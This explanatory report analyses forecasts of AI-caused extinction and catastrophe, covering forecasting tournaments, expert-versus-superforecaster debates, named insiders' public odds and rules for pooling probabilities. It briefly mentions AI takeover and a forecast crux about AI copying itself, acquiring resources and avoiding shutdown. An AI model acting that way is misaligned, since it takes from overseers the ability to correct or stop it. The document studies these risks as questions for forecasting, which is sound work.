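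In their explanations, the teams disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and about how it could kill everyone. Doubters argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to reach them. Those who were more worried listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that don't exist yet, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether people would put AI in charge of critical systems. Some thought people would see this as too dangerous, and others thought the efficiency gains would be too tempting.

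After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change by other means. On this assumption, the 78 superforecasters who replied gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1%. Their earlier median for extinction caused by AI, without the assumption, was 0.225%. For AI experts, the median was 2% without the assumption and 6% with it. The Institute concluded that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume AGI, but this may be too strong, because the follow-up question did not say that AI had to be the cause. Superforecasters had already given extinction from all causes a median of 1% in the main tournament, so anyone who took the new question literally could answer 1% without raising their estimate for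 AI.

### Why the debate changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the result can't embarrass them for decades, than if participants simply weighed the evidence and revised their probabilities. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI fit this account, since their forecasts were extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

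But the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts either, and there are more ordinary explanations. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The groups argued in comment threads when many participants were already tired of the project. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction by AI before, and that two months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

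Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, seemed to give the lower figures some support. In both groups, people who scored well gave lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. But five people is a very small sample, and the pattern could arise without any special insight, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who shared the superforecasters' low estimates would have predicted those estimates well by projecting their own. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

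### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again, with fewer people and much more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the participants and their arguments. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of this second group.

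The two groups argued online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

The participants estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems rule over billions of living people would not count, so these figures leave out most of what other surveys call disempowerment. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after coming to think that an AI takeover was more likely to take a form the definition excludes.

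| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic, and the groups' medians differed by a factor of more than 160. Most of the change came from six concerned participants who lowered their estimates. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk, so the sceptics' arguments don't explain those three changes. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and governments were starting to react.

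Both groups could list the other side's main arguments, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned view left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own list began with the reverse claim, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The choice between these two claims also divided Soares and Carlsmith, and each group seems to have made it before the debate began.

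The difficulty of killing every last person also explains little of the gap. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

Both groups thought AI would probably become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need great physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

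The two sides came much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in people's average rating of their own well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Because both the horizon and the outcomes changed, it's unclear which narrowed the gap. Still, "sceptic" is a misleading name for someone who gives AI a 30% chance of eventually doing humanity that much damage, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

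The two groups reasoned differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about what this shows. One thought that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because the historical record can't support them. Another answered that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to convince people with a good record of prediction is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too.

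### What would change their minds by 2030

The organisers also asked each side what evidence would change its mind. Participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100, and then estimated how likely the most promising ones were. The table shows some of the median answers. For comparison, the groups' initial forecasts were 25% and 0.10%.

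| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction by AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
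| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

How much a crux matters depends on how likely the event is and how far it would move someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone whose estimate is 20% and who thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show a dangerous ability by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average to her current 20%, because otherwise she should change her estimate now.

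Under this rule, a sceptic can name discoveries that would alarm her, but she has to think them unlikely. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, she can't also think there is a 20% chance of finding evidence that would raise her estimate to 1%, because then her current estimate would have to be at least 0.2% (0.2 × 1%).

Both groups would revise their estimates most if people like themselves changed their minds. Sceptics would increase their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but would keep it the same if safety researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that each group would take a change of mind among similar people as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they may simply trust those people more.

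The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown was one of the few that mattered to both sides. The answer would come from tests by METR or a similar organisation that examines AI models for dangerous abilities. Sceptics would take a positive result as proof that the theory describes real machines. The concerned group already half expected a positive result, so they would learn more from several more years without one. Even so, the answer would be expected to narrow a typical pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. The median participant on either side would have learned nothing from the answers on some popular topics, including whether AI raises US economic growth above 4% a year and whether the US government makes companies test AI systems before deployment.

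### The 2026 panel

The Institute now puts new questions to a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a major harm event by the end of 2050, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

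These are the highest figures any of the Institute's groups has given here, and superforecasters gave the highest. The event is far milder than a catastrophe, since one bad plane crash can kill more than 50 people. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying by 62% gives overall chances of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

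Experts in the same survey answered a question about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They gave separate answers for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
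| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

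The panel's 10% by 2100, which assumes rapid progress, is a little below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without any assumption about speed. The panel's overall figure is presumably between 2% and 10%. The estimate is probably lower because the Institute asked different experts, since it would be odd if four years of fast progress had reassured people. The 2022 figure came from only 30 people, and about 42% of all the experts in that tournament had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

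Experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some who attributed a high share to AI thought it would become so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. On that view, a war or an epidemic could count as an AI catastrophe.

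### Eighteen risks above 10%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, contains much more alarming numbers. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

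For each risk in their own area of expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic result if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at or above 5%.

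It would be a mistake to combine the eighteen probabilities, because several of the categories overlap and one cause could bring about several disasters together. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, for example, might count under both of the two highest categories. If the eighteen were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a joint probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

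For these percentages, an outcome was "catastrophic" if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something without a price, such as democracy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 times as many deaths. The financial threshold is even lower in human terms, since $100 billion is well under the cost of a single hurricane, going by Carlsmith's comparison with Hurricane Katrina. It was only $10 billion in the first version of the scale, but Saeri and colleagues raised it after a trial because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion in damage every year.

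Ordinary crime may still be enough to reach the $100 billion threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. If an expert added the years together, losses at that rate would pass $100 billion in five years, although AI accounts for only part of the total.

The financial threshold also makes the MIT figures look more consistent with those from the Institute's panel, whose experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The MIT experts may still be more worried, since they gave similar probabilities for individual risks and their threshold for deaths was much higher. They were specialists in AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and each answered only about the dangers they worked on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that all of this could push the estimates up. Nobody scored the experts' answers or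 paid them for accuracy.

The effect of the threshold is clearest when the deadline stays the same. All of these figures are for 2050:

| What AI has to do by 2050 | Experts | Superforecasters | Year of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in one event | 62% | 70% | 2026 |
| Kill over 10% of humanity within five years | 5% | 0.73% | 2022 |
| Leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1.1% | 0.03% | 2022 |

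From the top row to the bottom, the experts' figure falls by a factor of about 56 and the superforecasters' by more than 2,000. The difference in years can't explain this, because experts in 2026 gave the middle outcome between 1% and 5%, depending on the pace of progress. So the headline "experts see a 62% chance of major harm from AI" is compatible with experts giving extinction a 1% chance. Superforecasters are not generally more relaxed about AI than experts are. They expect accidents but doubt that these will escalate and end the world.

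### Does a good record on short questions count?

Whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters depends partly on who has been right before. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts.

Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results language models achieved on three tests, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

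| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results favour the experts over the superforecasters. Dividing each expert figure by the corresponding superforecaster figure and multiplying the ratios gives a factor of about 65, but that assumes the results are independent. The same rapid improvement in AI models lies behind all four, so the real factor is much smaller.

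The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

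Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

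The Institute then looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risks up to 2100, but the correlations were all close to zero. A reader therefore can't settle the dispute by trusting whoever was most accurate.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant to long-range questions. The test was small, with thirty-eight questions over less than three years, and only some of them concerned AI. The participants' scores were also close together. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts no change does well on such questions, and would also do well on the question of extinction in every year before it happened.

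Research on other subjects adds little. In a well-known comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and others have found that experts can beat simple extrapolation on some political questions over 25 years, though they are much less accurate over 25 years than over two. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers 78 years, and the event in question has never happened.

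The experts' better forecasts of AI progress also bear on only part of the disagreement. A superforecaster who was wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad has good reason to expect powerful AI sooner. But the sceptics in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and still put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. That low figure depends on what they think such AI would do and how people would respond, and results on a mathematics test are not evidence about either.

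More results will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The cruxes from the 2023 study also resolve around then. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust the 2100 odds of whichever side does better on those questions.

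## Odds given in public by named people

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its participants a fixed question and publishes the median for each group. The odds most people have heard come from individuals, who chose their own words in a post, an interview or an essay and often did not specify the outcome or the deadline.

### How the figures reached the public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability, but Hubinger gave one that night in a post backing him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts and one in which their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

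Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with posts about earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

Journalists then put the question to better-known people, including Hinton on the BBC and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on CNN. At the end of the month Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving gave his coin-toss estimate in one of them. In another, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, estimated the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn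 companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

### Ten statements

Some of the best-known figures are hard to trace to when and where the speaker gave them. Axios lists estimates by Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, all without deadlines. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, puts Yudkowsky's estimate above 95%, whereas International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* says he refuses to give a percentage. gcoleman86, in *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy*, reports a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now writes scenarios of how AI may develop.

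In the table, "none given" means that neither the speaker's quoted words nor the press reports supply that part.

| Speaker | Where and when | Event | Condition | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Essay in *Time*, 3 October 2026 | Everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI | None given | None given | About 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | Post on X, 8 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | None given | A decade | Over 10% |
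| Geoffrey Hinton | BBC *Newsnight*, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | None given | A decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda | Palisade interview, September 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | None given | None given | At least 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Remark to Axios, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | 25% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | *The Diary of a CEO*, 2026 | Everyone dies, or something close to it | AI stays on its current path | None given | 70% |
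| Elon Musk | None given | "P(doom)", undefined | None given | None given | About 20% |
| Yann LeCun | Post on X | "P(doom)", undefined | None given | None given | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Online video | "P(doom)", undefined | None given | None given | 99.99% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Book with Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | None given | No percentage; over 95% in Shendruk's list |

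Only Hubinger and Hinton give both a definite outcome and a deadline. Nanda's "at least 10%" may be a weaker claim than Hubinger's "over 10%". If Nanda means 10% over all future time and expects half of that risk to fall within ten years, his answer to Hubinger's question would be about 5%.

Hinton called Hubinger's 10%, which was already in the news, not unreasonable. This is weaker than a forecast of his own, because someone whose estimate is 5% or 20% could say the same. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. A month earlier, he had given CNN his usual 10 to 20%, which takes into account the views of less worried colleagues, and said that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

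LeCun's comparison gives a number only if the reader knows his odds of nuclear war and what he counts as a holocaust. In 2022, superforecasters put the odds of a nuclear holocaust at 4% if that means killing a tenth of humanity, and at 0.074% if it means killing everyone. Going by those odds, his comparison could mean 1% under the first definition or 0.01% under the second.

Reports of Musk's odds of doom differ. Axios gives "around 20%" in one article and "as high as 20%" in another, while Shendruk gives 10 to 30%. Shendruk uses "doom" to mean human extinction, and Axios uses the word more loosely. Neither gives a deadline for Musk's figure, so a reader can't tell whether he changed his mind or the writers summarised different remarks.

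Near 100%, small differences in percentages can reflect large disagreements. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves humanity one chance in 10,000, while 95% leaves it one in 20, which is 500 times better. Yudkowsky's 95% may also depend on the condition in his book, that someone builds superhuman AI. If so, a person who accepts his figure but sees an even chance that governments will stop anyone from building it should put the overall risk at about 48%.

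### Amodei's change of wording

Amodei's latest definite figure is 25%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeats it without giving a probability that things go well. That probability isn't necessarily the other 75%, which also covers mediocre and moderately bad futures. Other outlets quote a range of 10 to 25%, which International Business Times gives as the chance of a "civilizational catastrophe".

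Amodei avoided giving his own number on CNN in September 2026. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes him as saying there is some chance of things going wrong but that it is "not all that high". He said he used to give unconditional probabilities because they were easy to express. He now objects that "a 10% chance" makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depends on which path people take. He thinks the chance of disaster is very low on the right path and higher than 10% on the wrong one. He said going too slowly would also be dangerous, because the wrong people would end up in charge of the technology.

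Giving separate odds for each path shows what people could do about the risk, but they still need an overall figure. Suppose disaster has a 2% chance on the right path and a 30% chance on the wrong one. Someone who gives the industry a 30% chance of taking the wrong path should put the overall risk at 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 10%. If she raises that chance to 60%, the overall risk is about 19%. Amodei didn't say how likely he thinks the wrong path is.

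His "not all that high" may therefore be lower than his earlier 25%, or it may be the same estimate in gentler words. He may also be giving odds on a different event. If he counts AI in the hands of the wrong people as things going wrong, that event includes much more than extinction.

### From a decade to a century

Two estimates should be matched on outcome and conditions before their time horizons are adjusted. Hubinger's and Irving's are convenient to compare because both give the chance that everyone dies and neither states a condition. This comparison assumes that Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% a decade, that the risk is the same in every decade, and that Irving means by 2100.

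If the risk of extinction is 10% each decade, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving each one. About 7.4 decades remain until the end of 2100, so the chance of surviving them all is 0.9^7.4, or 46%. The risk of extinction by 2100 is therefore 54%, and it passes 50% around 2092. Conversely, a 50% risk by 2100 equals 1 − 0.5^(1/7.4), or about 9% a decade. On these assumptions, "10%" and "a coin toss" don't conflict, and Irving is slightly less pessimistic than Hubinger.

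Constant risk is a strong assumption, and Irving's account doesn't fit it. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. If the deaths also came within ten years, his figure for the decade would be 50%, five times Hubinger's. If that rate continued, the risk would exceed 99% by 2100, which Irving doesn't claim.

The next table starts with a 10% risk in the first decade and varies only what happens afterwards.

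| Risk in later decades | Total risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None, because people have solved the problem | 10% |
| Half as high in each decade as in the one before | 19% |
| 10% in every decade | 54% |
| 20% in every decade | 78% |

Hubinger told critics that he worries about superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves, not about present chatbots. If such a system arrives once and people either control it or don't, most of the danger will come in a short period. The danger could instead persist or grow if many companies and states can build one and each new system needs fresh precautions.

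The risk is also unlikely to stay constant from decade to decade, because we don't know how dangerous AI is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superhuman AI is harmless and a 20% chance that it is very hard to control, in which case it has a 50% chance of killing everyone in any given decade. The risk in the first decade is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If humanity survives, the chance that AI is hard to control falls to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, and the risk in the second decade falls to under 6%. The total risk can never exceed 20%, however long the period.

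A 10% risk per decade compounds to 54% by 2100 only if each decade brings a new and independent danger. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns facts that stay the same from one decade to the next, such as how hard it is to control a system more intelligent than its makers. A forecaster who thinks the danger depends on such facts can say "10% in the next decade" and still reject "a coin toss by 2100".

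Journalists can also change a forecast's time frame by accident. Hubinger put the risk at 10% over a decade, but The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) and Shendruk both shorten that period to end in 2030, as the L.A. Times did in its summary. At a constant rate, a 10% risk between September 2026 and the end of 2030 would amount to about 22% over ten years, more than double the risk he described.

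### Who gets asked and who gets quoted

Palisade says in its FAQ that its interviewees are not representative, SMARTmania reports. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12, only one of them with someone who had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The videos are good evidence that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but we can't tell from them what share of their colleagues feel the same way.

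Interviewers may also word the question differently for different people. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is a set of interviews in which the interviewer asked for a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe. It notes that the questions changed gradually and that the interviewer didn't always ask them exactly as printed.

A list of famous estimates would be expected to skew high, because people who think the danger is negligible have less reason to work out a probability and editors have less reason to print it. Half of the ten people in the table above gave 25% or more, compared with 26% of the researchers in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey. A quarter of the surveyed researchers gave 1% or less, and among the ten only LeCun might belong in that group. The comparison is rough because the ten answered different questions.

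Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing the estimates directly because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary. It also marks the people who lead or co-founded companies that build the most advanced AI, and says that this label notes their professional constraints and does not accuse them of dishonesty.

How often the public hears a number depends on more than the evidence for it. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had made Coxon's argument before him. But by September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and more people were ready to listen to a warning about AI companies. Lichtenberg also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who use the term "availability cascade" for a belief that comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing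 it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence that the warning is true or false.

Repetition can also make one estimate look like several. Hinton was commenting on a 10% figure already in circulation, and Nanda works in the same small field as Hubinger, where people discuss these odds. Someone who heard 10% from all three within a month might still count three independent judgements.

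### Marketing or understatement

Critics suspect that AI companies encourage alarm because it makes their products sound powerful. According to Axios, these critics say Anthropic and OpenAI want to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour established companies. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and some people saw it as calculated marketing. Shendruk adds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as fraud using faked videos, and from the people who profit from that harm.

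Coxon denied in his resignation post that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Kokotajlo risked close to $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement restricting what he could say about the company, according to gcoleman86. Giving up money is good evidence that a person believes the warning, but it does little to show whether 10% or 70% is the right number, because people also make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be wrong.

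In Shendruk's list, the heads of AI companies give the lower estimates: above 0% for Sam Altman of OpenAI, 10 to 25% for Amodei and 10 to 30% for Musk. The highest come from people outside the companies, including Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at over 80%. This pattern also counts against marketing as the main explanation, since one would then expect the company heads to give the highest estimates.

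This doesn't clear the companies entirely. A moderate figure might suit them best, since it makes the technology sound powerful but not intolerable. Apart from marketing, people who think disaster is nearly certain are unlikely to run an AI company. Outsiders have interests too, because organisations that warn about AI need donors and authors need readers.

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind took seriously the charge that warnings about AI are marketing, and in her Palisade interview she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. Other participants said their concern was sincere. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to tell prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose dangers to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't ordinary advertising, but it also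 isn't much evidence about the odds.

Several people claim that the bias runs the other way. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Irving thinks recent warnings understate how serious the situation is. Amodei went further and accused the industry of having lied about the dangers, in a CBS News interview titled *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*. If they are right, the odds of a bad outcome that people inside the companies give in public are too low.

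Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that nobody can independently verify what Coxon says he heard in private. His colleagues may have spoken more freely to him because he was worried too, so he may have heard more fear than most employees feel. His claim also doesn't specify how much private estimates differ from public ones. An executive who says 10% in public might privately believe 15% or 60%.

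People might publish odds that are too high for marketing reasons or too low out of caution, and the same person might do both on different occasions. The AI Impacts survey is only a weak check on these biases because it probably reached too few people at the leading companies. An anonymous poll of those companies' staff could test for both biases if the question specified an outcome and a deadline, and if executives answered the same question in public.

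## Combining estimates that disagree

An anonymous poll of AI companies' staff would produce many different estimates, as existing surveys do. To report a single number, the pollsters would have to choose a rule for combining them, usually the median, the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds. Applied to the same answers, these rules can give results that differ by a factor of two or more.

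### Three rules and five estimates

Suppose n forecasters give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The median is the middle one, and the arithmetic mean is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of the forecasters' odds, where a probability p has odds p/(1 − p). If this mean is O, the combined probability is O/(1 + O).

The five estimates 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 90% have a median of 10% and an arithmetic mean of 26%. As odds, they are 1/99, 1/19, 1/9, 1/3 and 9, and their product is 1/5,643. The fifth root of that product, 0.178, is the geometric mean of the odds, which converts to a probability of 0.178/1.178, or 15%. The table also shows how the results change if the lowest or highest forecaster becomes more extreme.

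| Rule | Original estimates | 90% becomes 99.9% | 1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Arithmetic mean | 26.2% | 28.2% | 26.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.1% | 31.3% | 4.3% |

The median stays the same after both changes. The arithmetic mean rises by two points when the pessimist becomes nearly certain, but hardly moves when the optimist lowers her estimate a thousandfold, because her estimate was only 1% to begin with. The geometric mean of odds changes substantially in both cases, because going from 90% to 99.9% multiplies the pessimist's odds by 111, and going from 1% to 0.001% divides the optimist's by about 1,000.

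This sensitivity becomes a problem when people answer 0% or 100%. With the geometric mean of odds, a single 0% makes the combined estimate 0%, even if everyone else is very worried, and a single 100% makes it 100%. If a group includes both, the result is undefined. AI researchers have given both answers, so an analyst would first have to replace them with something like 0.01% and 99.99%, and the result would depend on the replacements. Another option is to drop the highest and lowest estimates and average the rest, which *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, calls a trimmed opinion pool. This gives 13.3% in all three columns of the example.

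The geometric mean has to use odds because using raw probabilities can give results that don't add up to 100%. In *Aggregating forecasts*, Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%, which are odds of 4 and 99. The geometric mean of these odds corresponds to a 95.2% chance of rain. Using the probabilities directly would give 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to only 93.5%.

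### What each rule assumes

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when various rules give exactly the right probability. The arithmetic mean is right if the forecasters describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. An outsider who thinks one of the five has the correct picture of AI, but has no idea which, should give each one-fifth weight, which gives 26%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who trusts experts but doesn't know whether to believe the one who says 1% or the one who says 10%. The arithmetic mean gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

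The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have each weighed everything they know. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that taking this mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, 0.001% is much further from 1% than 1% is from 10%, so the rule assumes that people who give extreme figures have correspondingly strong evidence. That assumption is reasonable for an insurer with long records, but less so for a person who writes 0.001% to mean "practically impossible".

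The rule also handles new evidence well. Suppose all five forecasters learn something that doubles their odds of disaster. The geometric mean of their odds doubles too, and the combined probability goes from 15% to 26%. The arithmetic mean goes from 26% to 33%, which multiplies its odds by only about 1.4, even though every forecaster's odds doubled.

Using the median means assuming that most forecasters are sensible and that it doesn't matter how far the others are from the middle. This keeps jokes, typing errors and cranks from having much effect on the result. But if the person at 90% has seen something the others haven't, their estimate also has little effect.

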